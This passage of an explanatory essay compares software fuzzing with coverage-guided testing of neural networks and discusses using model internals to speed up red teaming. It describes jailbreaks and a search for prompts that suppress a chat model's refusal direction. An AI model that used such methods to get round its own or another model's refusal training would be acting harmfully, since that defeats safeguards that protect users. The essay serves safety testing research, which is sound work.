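# Guiding Red Teaming with Model Internals: Lessons from White-Box Fuzzing

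## How program fuzzing works and what changes when the program is a neural network

Fuzzing is an automated way to test software. A tool called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs a program on each and keeps the useful ones to modify further. The usual aim is to find security bugs, such as one that makes an image viewer write outside its own memory when it opens a malformed file. Red teaming is similarly a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make an AI model fail or misbehave.

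Much red teaming treats the model as a black box, so the tester sees only prompts and replies. Many program fuzzers also record which parts of the program an input runs, and some solve equations to find inputs that reach parts not yet run. A tester can likewise read a neural network's internals while it runs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using knowledge of these internals to speed up red teaming. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Whether this approach works as well for networks as it does for programs depends on how fuzzing gets its results and how much of that mechanism applies to networks.

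### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzers differ a good deal, but *Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes them with one general-purpose model. The fuzzing loop starts from seeds, which are sample inputs. The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that ships with the Clang compiler, recommends a varied collection of valid and invalid seeds, such as small PNG, JPG and GIF files for a graphics library. libFuzzer can also start without seeds, but this is less efficient if the program expects complex, structured input.

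A scheduler then picks which stored input to change next. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes the basic design of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), another widely used fuzzer, though the maintainers of AFL++, AFL's successor, mark the document as outdated. AFL scores each stored input by its running time and file size, then selects low-scoring inputs that together cover everything seen so far. This favoured set is usually 5 to 10 times smaller than the full pool. While any favoured inputs are waiting for their first turn, AFL skips 99% of the non-favoured inputs.

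Each change to an input is called a mutation. AFL starts with systematic edits. It flips bits, adds and subtracts small integers, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as the largest integer the machine can hold. Later it applies several random edits to the same input and splices different inputs together. With minor exceptions, AFL has no model of how a given edit will affect the program, and it guides the search by choosing which of the resulting inputs to keep.

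To make that decision, the fuzzer needs instrumentation, meaning a few extra instructions at every branch point, where the program chooses between two continuations. AFL's instrumentation records edges, which are pairs of code blocks that run one after the other. The runs A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks, but only the second contains the edge from B to D. AFL also counts how often each edge runs and sorts the counts into buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). It notices when an edge runs twice instead of once, because the count moves to a new bucket, but ignores the difference between 47 and 48 runs of a loop, which fall in the same bucket.

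With coverage feedback, the fuzzer saves any input that produces a new edge or a new bucket as a starting point for later mutations, and discards the rest. The libFuzzer documentation has a toy program that fails only when its input begins with the three bytes "HI!". Three random bytes have a one in 256³ chance of matching, or about one in 16.8 million. With feedback, an input that begins with "H" runs a new branch, so the fuzzer saves it and can then search for the "I". If every mutation changed only the next byte needed, and gave it a random value, the three steps would take about 3 × 256 = 768 tries on average. Real mutations often change the wrong byte, but the fuzzer still needs far fewer tries than random guessing would. In the documentation's sample log, it reaches new code at executions 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 on its way to the failure.

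AFL++ also gives figures for a real program, GNU patch, which applies lists of edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code. Saving inputs that reached new blocks raised this to 855, saving those with new edges raised it to 1,452, and adding the hit-count buckets raised it to 1,765, nearly eight times as many as blind fuzzing. In a second experiment, the fuzzer started from a valid edit list and made no random mutations. Blind fuzzing then reached 1,101 blocks and the full AFL method reached 1,452, only about a third more. The gap was probably smaller because the valid edit list already reached much of the code that the fuzzer had to discover in the first experiment. These are single figures for one program, so they help illustrate the mechanism but are weaker evidence of how large its effect is.

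The growing pool of test cases matters for anyone copying the loop. In AFL's tests, it let the fuzzer explore several incompatible features of a file format side by side. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single test case and evolved it to maximise coverage, but that greedy approach did no better than blind fuzzing in the same tests.

Besides steering the fuzzer, coverage helps testers judge how thorough their tests have been. A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring which internal parts or states a set of tests has exercised, usually as a fraction. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) warns that AFL++'s internal map guides the fuzzer but does not show which functions or branches a campaign reached. The map is a compressed record, and in a program with 50,000 branches about 30% of its entries collide. A signal can therefore steer a search well but measure thoroughness poorly, and the reverse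 is also possible.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every fuzzer needs a test oracle, which decides whether a run counts as a failure. For many security bugs, the oracle only has to detect a crash, which is easy. Testers also add limits on time and memory, as well as sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program at memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

Wrong answers are harder to catch than crashes. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 does not crash, so a fuzzer will miss the bug unless it has an independent way to know the right result. The difficulty of deciding whether a program behaved correctly on an arbitrary input is called the oracle problem. *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) got around it for some Unix utilities by comparing two implementations that were supposed to do the same thing. Where the outputs differed, at least one was wrong, so the comparison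 exposed functional errors that did not cause crashes.

Even a crash sometimes needs interpretation, because a badly written test program can crash when the library being tested has no bug. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes an experimental system in which a language model examines each new crash and judges whether it was caused by a bug in the library or by the test program.

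### Solving for an input

Engineers classify fuzzers by how much information about the program they use. Black-box fuzzers use only inputs and outputs. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer add lightweight coverage feedback. White-box fuzzers analyse the program's logic and calculate inputs that will make it follow a chosen path.

An example with a single branch shows why the calculation can be worth the time it takes. Suppose a program reaches a bug only if a 32-bit input x equals 10. Only one of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values triggers the bug, so random testing at 10,000 runs per second would take about five days on average to find it. Plain coverage feedback doesn't help, because inputs of 11 and 3 billion take the same branch, and the feedback doesn't show that 11 is closer to 10.

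A white-box fuzzer can run the program once with x = 0 and record the condition that held at the branch, x ≠ 10. It negates the condition and passes x = 10 to a constraint solver, which returns 10. The fuzzer then reaches the bug after one query and one more run. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), describe the chance of taking the branch as effectively 0.5.

DART does the same for chains of conditions. One of its examples is a function of two integers that fails if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10:

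1. DART picks random values, x = 269,167,349 and y = 889,801,541. They satisfy the first condition and miss the second, so nothing fails.
2. During the run it records x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. This is the path condition, the set of constraints an input must satisfy to follow a given route.
3. It negates the last constraint and solves for x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The solution sets x to 10 and leaves y alone.
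4. The second run fails as predicted.

The technique later became known as concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs a program on a concrete input and records symbolic constraints, then changes the constraints and solves them to find new inputs. When DART's solver cannot handle an operation, such as multiplying two unknowns, DART substitutes a concrete value from the current run and continues. It can then no longer guarantee that it has explored every path. On oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, DART found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions.

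KLEE treats the input as an unknown instead of starting with concrete values. When both sides of a branch are possible, it copies the program and follows both, keeping a path condition for each copy. When a copy ends or hits an error, KLEE solves that copy's path condition to get a real input. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in the heavily used GNU Coreutils for more than 15 years. Its tests covered, on average, over 90% of the lines in each Coreutils tool.

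*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) gave whitebox fuzzing its name and introduced SAGE, which applied the method to large Windows applications. Symbolic analysis of one long run takes a lot of computation, so SAGE tries to get as many new inputs from it as possible. It negates each constraint in the path condition in turn, rather than only the last, then ranks the resulting inputs by how many new code blocks the program runs on them. SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in shipped Windows applications and also detected a critical vulnerability in animated cursor handling that extensive black-box fuzzing had missed.

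All of these tools run into path explosion. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion, and loops add more. KLEE held up to 95,982 copies of a single small utility in memory at once. Constraint solving is the other bottleneck, and in KLEE it almost always took up most of the computation. Modern tools use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that none exist. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) lists non-linear arithmetic, floating-point numbers and complex string operations as difficult for these solvers. Neural networks consist largely of non-linear floating-point arithmetic, so solving them exactly is likely to be hard.

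libFuzzer offers an option between blind mutation and exact solving that takes less computation than solving. It can count the bits in which the two numbers in a comparison differ and treat a new count as new coverage. The fuzzer can then distinguish an input that matches the target in 20 of 32 bits from one that matches in 12, and progress toward a match gradually. According to LLVM's documentation, the feature may slow the program by up to a factor of two and multiply the number of stored inputs. In return, the fuzzer gets a measure of distance instead of the yes-or-no result of an ordinary branch. Neural networks provide such measures throughout their computation.

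### What a tester can read inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks read the current vector and add their result to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

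h′ = h(ℓ) + attention(h(ℓ))

h(ℓ+1) = h′ + feedforward(h′)

where attention also reads the vectors at earlier positions. The running sum h is the residual stream. Every block takes its input from it and writes its output back to it, which makes it a convenient place to look.

The feed-forward block consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs h by learned weights w, sums the products, adds a constant b and applies a non-linear function σ, which gives a = σ(w·h + b). An activation is the number a neuron produces for a given input, or the vector a layer produces. A common textbook choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

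Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and that attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) have the same problem. Researchers therefore often work with directions instead. A direction is a vector v in activation space whose presence correlates with a concept or behaviour, and the product v·h measures how strongly it is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the idea that models represent concepts linearly in this way as one of the field's core hypotheses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, can find many directions at once.

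A tester with the model's weights can also compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as one neuron's activation, would change if any one input number rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every input number.

A transformer first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input. Activations from prefill are therefore available before the model starts its reply, and reading them takes much less compute than generating a long reply and judging it.

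### The correspondence and where it breaks

These parts line up with the parts of a fuzzer, up to a point.

| Program fuzzing | Neural network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Branch that an input runs | Neuron or SAE feature that an input activates | Nearly every neuron computes on every input |
| Path through the program | Pattern of active and inactive neurons | Activations are continuous, so the tester must choose where "active" begins |
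| Mutated bytes | Changed tokens, words or sentences | A small edit can change what the prompt asks for |
| Crash | Reply that a judge counts as a failure | Judges can disagree or err |
| Constraint solver | Gradient search, or SMT search over the network's arithmetic | Gradients guarantee nothing, and exact search becomes too expensive as networks grow |

ReLU neurons resemble program branches most closely in a tiny network. Suppose a network has two neurons that compute ReLU(x − 3) and ReLU(5 − x). Only the second is active when x is below 3, and only the first is active when x is above 5. Both are active under the path condition 3 < x < 5, and a solver can return x = 4, just as it would for a program with two branches. Concolic testing of networks builds on this similarity. But 100 ReLU neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns, and many current language models replace ReLU with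 smooth functions that have no sharp boundary between off and on.

A test cannot expose a bug in code it does not run, which is the basic reason that reaching new code helps a fuzzer. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron computes something for every prompt, so there is hardly any unexecuted code to reach. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, come closer to having real branches.) A criterion such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test, has to impose a cutoff that the network itself does not have. If activations are divided into bins that are too fine, every prompt counts as new and the pool fills with near-duplicates, while if the bins are too coarse, no prompt counts as new. AFL also requires a choice of bucket sizes, but its buckets add detail to a record of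 executed branches that is already meaningful. Whether an unusual activation makes a failure more likely is an empirical question.

Continuity also gives the tester more guidance in a network than in a program. The branch x = 10 has no gradient to follow, but a neuron below its threshold still has a value of w·h + b, and the gradient of that value shows which changes to the input vectors would raise it.

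Gradients are less useful when the input is text, because following a gradient might lead to a vector that lies between the vectors of several tokens, which no prompt can produce. The search has to return to actual tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. A solver for file bytes doesn't have this problem because its answer is already a file.

Language models are also slower and less predictable to test than the programs fuzzers usually run. LLVM's guidance is that programs under test should be fast and as deterministic as possible, because random behaviour makes similar inputs look different and enlarges the pool. By default, AFL abandons a run that takes more than about five times the normal running time, with the limit rounded up to the next multiple of 20 milliseconds. A language model may take seconds to reply and often picks its tokens at random,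 so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time. Prefill avoids most of these problems. The same prompt gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences.

Fuzzing engineers can often avoid the oracle problem by looking for crashes, but it is unavoidable when the program is a neural network. Suppose a model has instructions to keep the password "plum" secret. A simple oracle that searches each reply for the word will miss a reply that describes a purple fruit with a four-letter name, and it will flag a harmless recipe for plum jam. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, raise the same problem because someone has to decide whether the reply really complies. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the oracle counts as model failures, so any reply the oracle misjudges is also miscounted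 in the rate.

### Two meanings of "white-box", and the proposal itself

"White-box" means different things in fuzzing and machine learning. In fuzzing, it refers to constraint-based analysis like that of DART, KLEE and SAGE. In machine learning, it means access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, regardless of how the tester uses them. A red-teaming tool that scores prompts by the activations they produce and mutates the best ones is white-box in the machine-learning sense, but its design is closer to that of AFL, a grey-box fuzzer. SAGE's record is therefore weak evidence of how well such a tool would work.

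Sharkey and colleagues use the word in the machine-learning sense. Apollo Research compiled their review for Schmidt Sciences from the views of researchers at many institutions. Sharkey and colleagues observe that several red-teaming methods already need gradients, and that "we could additionally leverage interpretability insights to accelerate red-teaming". They cite Casper and colleagues (2024) for the broader idea that interpretability can help with attacks on models. They also argue that because developers can see inside their models and users often cannot, a developer who uses this access to search for failures and finds none has a stronger safety argument than one who searches with only a user's access.

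Sharkey and colleagues' main example uses a direction in chat models that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found to be causally important for refusing harmful requests. Lin and colleagues (2024) then searched for inputs that minimise the residual stream's projection onto this direction (r·h in the notation above, where r is the refusal direction). Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this "may be more efficient" than optimising over the whole model, but they do not measure how much more efficient it is. They also expect that tracing an output back to the parts of the prompt responsible for it could help human red teamers work faster.

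The refusal direction is a favourable case, because Arditi and colleagues had shown that it affects behaviour. For many other internal signals, the evidence of such an effect is weaker. Sharkey and colleagues caution that it may be hard to tell features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. They argue that a method that flags both can still be useful for monitoring. Confusing the two is a bigger problem in a search, because maximising a feature that only recognises deception may return prompts about deception that the model answers honestly.

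## Counting neurons: coverage criteria and their record on image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers proposed more than a dozen coverage criteria for neural networks and tested them mainly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Tests on transformers, such as those in *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), came later. The image classifiers were small by current standards. LeNet-1, which reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, has 52 neurons. Others sorted photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) or ImageNet (1,000 classes), and the largest had about 94,000 neurons.

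The failures in most of these studies were adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the first of these criteria, neuron coverage. Write a(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x, T for the set of tests and |N| for the number of neurons. Then

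NC(T) = (number of neurons with a(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

where t is a threshold that the tester chooses.

For example, a layer of four neurons whose activations range from 0 to 1 might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0) on one test and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0) on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the first test covers neurons 1 and 3, the second covers neuron 2, and neither covers neuron 4, so coverage is 3/4. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers coverage to 1/4 for the same network and tests.

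Pei and colleagues showed why ordinary code coverage is no use for testing neural networks. Ten random test inputs ran all the Python code behind each of their 15 networks, while neuron coverage stayed below 34%. They also found that which neurons are active reflects what is in the image. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. A test set with more kinds of digit will therefore tend to have higher neuron coverage.

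At a low threshold, though, a few images can cover almost every neuron, and coverage then can't guide a long search. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a result in which 25 random MNIST images brought a digit classifier's neuron coverage close to 100%. Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. All 10,000 MNIST test images then covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in their three digit classifiers. The networks also differed, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap.

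### How DeepXplore searches for disagreements

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore around neuron coverage. The tool looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. Comparing networks avoids the oracle problem, just as comparing Unix utilities did for KLEE.

Suppose three classifiers all label a photo x as a car. DeepXplore picks one of them at random, say the first, and also picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes the photo to increase

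J(x) = p₂(x) + p₃(x) − λ₁·p₁(x) + λ₂·a(n, x)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three networks assign to "car". The first three terms favour photos that the second and third networks still label as a car and the first does not. The last term favours photos that activate neuron n. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to decide how much each goal counts.

Every term has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so DeepXplore can repeatedly take a small step in the direction that raises J until the networks disagree. It then saves the photo, updates its record of covered neurons and moves on to another seed. At each step, it adjusts the gradient to satisfy constraints that keep the photo realistic. One constraint lets it only brighten or darken the whole photo. In one road scene, a driving network correctly turned left, but when DeepXplore made the scene slightly darker, the network turned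 right, into the guardrail.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, two of which contained malware instead of images. From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, each in about a second on a laptop. These figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the coverage term contributed. A smaller experiment on MNIST does show this, because the researchers ran the search with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1).

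| Run | Disagreements, coverage off | Disagreements, coverage on | Average distance from seed, off | Average distance from seed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, DeepXplore found about 12% fewer disagreements and raised neuron coverage by only a little over one percentage point. Pei and colleagues argue that the term is still worthwhile because it makes the inputs more diverse, whereas a search for disagreements alone can return many versions of the same fault. But they measure diversity by how much each image's pixels differ from its seed's. Images can differ more from their seeds and still expose the same fault, so the experiment doesn't show that the coverage term exposed more distinct faults.

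### Finer counts

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a more detailed record. They first run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest activation. For k-multisection coverage, they divide that range into k equal bins and count how many the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (bins reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

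In the four-neuron example with four bins per neuron, the activations of neuron 1 (0.9 and 0.2) fall in two different bins, as do those of neurons 2 and 3. Both activations of neuron 4 are zero, so they fall in the same bin. The tests reach 7 of the 16 bins, so coverage is 7/16.

Other criteria in DeepGauge look outside the training range. If the tests push U neurons above their training maximum and L neurons below their training minimum, then

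neuron boundary coverage = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

strong neuron activation coverage = U / |N|

Both are zero in the example, assuming the training limits are 0 and 1. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), such criteria are based on the idea that neuron states that familiar inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer:

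TKNC(T) = (neurons among the k most active in their layer on at least one test) / |N|

With k = 1, neuron 1 is the most active on the first test and neuron 2 on the second, so coverage is 2/4. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most-active neurons across all layers.

Ma and colleagues tested whether these measures respond to failures by measuring coverage on an ordinary test set and again after adding adversarial examples. Coverage usually rose. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, adding images from one attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. Ma and colleagues took these increases as a sign that higher coverage potentially means a better chance of finding defects.

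The comparison is weak evidence for that, because adding images can never lower any of these scores. On MNIST, the enlarged sets had 20,000 images and the original had 10,000. A fairer comparison would also have measured the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary images.

Some of Ma and colleagues' own results also count against the idea. They added 10,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST test set, generated with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to fool a classifier while changing the image as little as possible. Strong neuron activation coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes past their training maximum, stayed at 13.5% and 14.9% on two of the three digit classifiers.

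Top-k patterns have the opposite problem. On both ImageNet classifiers, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns even with k = 1, so nearly every image counted as new. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that k-multisection coverage gives almost every individual test the same score, because one test usually puts each neuron's output in exactly one bin.

### Pairs of neurons

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted a criterion that also captures how neurons affect each other, so they adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict rule from aviation software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. For example, if a program opens a valve when the tank is full and the pump is off, the tester needs one pair of tests in which only the tank's state changes and the decision flips, and another pair that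 does the same for the pump.

In the neural version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two inputs cover the pair under sign-sign coverage if the first neuron switches between active and inactive, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron switches too. The coverage score is the share of pairs that the test suite covers. In three variants, a large enough change in value replaces one or both switches.

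A test suite with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must be active on one of the two inputs. Sun and colleagues generated inputs with gradient search or linear programming, building on the method of *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). On ten small MNIST networks, their tests covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. But the linear programs also minimised the distance between the two inputs to find good adversarial examples, so the coverage criterion may explain only part of the adversarial rate.

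Sign-sign coverage also doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron the way MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two inputs give the first hidden layer activations of (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Only the first neuron switches, because their definition treats a weighted sum of zero as active, and the second neuron's sum is exactly zero on the first input. A neuron in the next layer computes 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃, which falls from 0.8 to −14, so it switches too and the pair of neurons counts as covered. But the negative value comes entirely from the second neuron. If only the first neuron's activation had changed, the result would have been 0, which still counts as active.

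### Distance from earlier inputs

Odena and Goodfellow's fuzzer, also called TensorFuzz, does without neuron counts. It stores the activation vector of every input it saves. When a mutated input produces a vector h, TensorFuzz looks up the nearest stored vector and saves the new input if

‖h − nearest stored vector‖ > L

where L is a distance that the tester sets. The two vectors in the four-neuron example are √(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.05 apart, so the second test is new if L is 1 and redundant if L is 1.1. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the final layer or the one before it. The rest of the loop resembles AFL's, with random mutations and a growing pool of saved inputs.

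TensorFuzz found more errors than random search in three experiments. In the first, part of a digit classifier was deliberately written badly so that rare inputs would produce an invalid number. TensorFuzz found such an input in all 10 runs, and random search found none in 10 runs of 100,000 samples each. In the second, a classifier's numerical precision was reduced from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images, but TensorFuzz found small changes that made them disagree for 70% of the images it started from. With the same number of mutations, random search found no new disagreements. The third experiment used a small text model with a list of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of them, and random search got it to produce one.

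These results are some of the clearest evidence in favour of an internal novelty signal, because they come from comparisons with random search, which lacks one. But random search is a weak baseline, and the systems were tiny. A gradient method might have done better on some of the tasks, although Odena and Goodfellow note that it is hard to say what gradient would lead towards an invalid number.

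Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure how far an input is from the training data instead of from earlier tests. For likelihood-based surprise, they estimate how densely the training data's activations cluster around those of the new input. If that density is f(x), then

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

so unusual activations give a high score. Distance-based surprise is for classifiers only. Let d₁ be the distance from the new input to the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class, and d₂ the distance from that example to the nearest one in any other class. All distances are between activation vectors. Then

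DSA(x) = d₁ / d₂

If the network labels a new photo as a cat, the nearest training cat is 2 units away and that cat is 4 units from the nearest dog, the score is 0.5.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores from zero to a chosen maximum into buckets and measures the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The maximum is needed because an input can be surprising without being useful. A photo of a traffic sign will have a high surprise score for an animal classifier, but the classifier's answer is of little use to the tester.

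Surprise scores separated adversarial examples from ordinary images with an area under the ROC curve of up to 100% on MNIST and 94.5% on CIFAR-10 (50% is chance). Retraining on adversarial examples with a wide range of surprise scores improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. Like the DeepGauge results, these rely on adversarial examples to represent failures.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

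Li, Ma, Xu and Cao (2019) questioned that standard in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the small regions into which the criteria divide a network's activations, while natural images were sparse. A search for adversarial examples is therefore likely to find failures in any region it enters, and may raise coverage only as a side effect. With natural images, Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network misclassified.

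In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of neuron coverage more directly by adding a coverage-increasing term to existing adversarial attacks. Higher coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects, with images that looked less natural and predictions that were less evenly spread across the classes. In DeepXplore's MNIST experiment, the coverage term also reduced the number of failures.

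*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2019) compared 25 metrics on 100 networks and found that improving coverage did not help to improve robustness. This finding matters more to a developer who wants to use coverage as evidence that a network is safe than to a red team, which needs a signal only to steer its search for one network's failures.

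Yan and colleagues (2020) studied both uses in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They too found that coverage was a poor guide to a network's quality. They also found that gradient-based attacks were better than coverage-guided search at finding defects and at producing examples for retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger network and higher-resolution images and reached the same conclusion.

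One finding from these two studies is more favourable to coverage. Retraining a network on examples from gradient-based attacks did not repair the failures that coverage-guided search had found. Yan and colleagues thought this might be because the coverage-guided tools could alter images in ways the gradient methods could not. But the replication limited both methods to the same general kind of change, and the failures still remained. The two methods seem to find different failures, so coverage-guided search may be worth running as a supplement even though it finds fewer.

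### Ranking tests by uncertainty

Testers can also use coverage to choose which inputs to label first. Labelling by hand is expensive, so they want the likely failures at the top of the list. *DeepGini* proposed a much simpler score that uses only the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that a classifier assigns to its classes:

G(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

An even split between two classes scores 0.5, while a 99-to-1 split scores about 0.02.

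Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, evaluated DeepGini on eight test sets with 32,200 trained networks and confirmed that it beats neuron coverage and surprise coverage. Simpler scores, such as the probability of the predicted class, worked as well as DeepGini. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) also found that ranking tests by coverage was neither effective nor efficient.

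These scores need no access to the network's internals. They will miss cases where the network is confidently wrong, so an internal signal could still be useful. But since the scores take almost no compute, a study that proposes an internal signal should include them as a baseline.

### Layers and causal relations

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted much of the criticism but defended the general idea of neuron coverage. They argued that the older criteria did badly because they treat each neuron separately and divide its activations into discrete states. A neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the prediction, and the neurons in a layer work together.

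Their criterion, NLC, starts from a layer's covariance matrix. The diagonal entries show how much each neuron varies over the test set, and the other entries show how much each pair of neurons varies together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all entries) / m²

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. In the four-neuron example, the tests differ from their average by plus or minus (0.35, −0.3, 0.25, 0), which gives (0.35 + 0.3 + 0.25)² / 16 ≈ 0.051. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold or a number of bins.

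To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they thought had an obvious order of diversity. One experiment used a model that classifies film reviews. They shuffled the words of 100 reviews to make one set as large as the real test set and another ten times larger. They argued that a good criterion should rank the real reviews first, the larger shuffled set second and the smaller one last. NLC did so, with scores of 1,280, 133 and 11. Only one of the 26 settings of older criteria gave that order. Most ranked the larger shuffled set first, which suggests that their scores depended more on the number of tests than on how varied the tests were. Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide a fuzzer and report that it found more errors, and more varied ones, than the alternatives.

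Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that NLC doesn't qualify as a coverage criterion, because adding a test should never lower coverage. If two tests activate a neuron at 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding tests at 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues noticed this and update the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests at 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if the tests at 10 and −10 do. In 20 random orderings of the same ImageNet test set, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

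NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Although Yuan and colleagues designed it to reflect every layer, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute the assumed ranking of the test sets. For image classifiers, Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's predictions make a poor test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A test set of such images detected 46 of them, while the ordinary test images detected 44. The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction from what the assumption predicts.

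Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped to create surprise adequacy, a rival to NLC, but the critics' main objections follow from NLC's formula, and anyone can check them. They call the fuzzing experiment properly designed, which makes sense because a fuzzer can work with a score that has no maximum. It only has to check whether a new input adds something to the ones it has already saved.

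*CC: Causality-Aware Coverage Criterion for Deep Neural Networks* (Ji, Ma, Yuan and Wang, 2023) was a second attempt to improve on neuron counts. Causal coverage uses statistical independence tests to infer which neurons influence which others, and credits a test set for revealing relations that earlier tests had not. Ji et al. report that it outperforms the older criteria on adversarial examples and on inputs that trigger a planted backdoor. However, activations that change together may have a common cause, so inferring influence from them requires assumptions that the tester may not be able to check.

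### The dispute over code coverage

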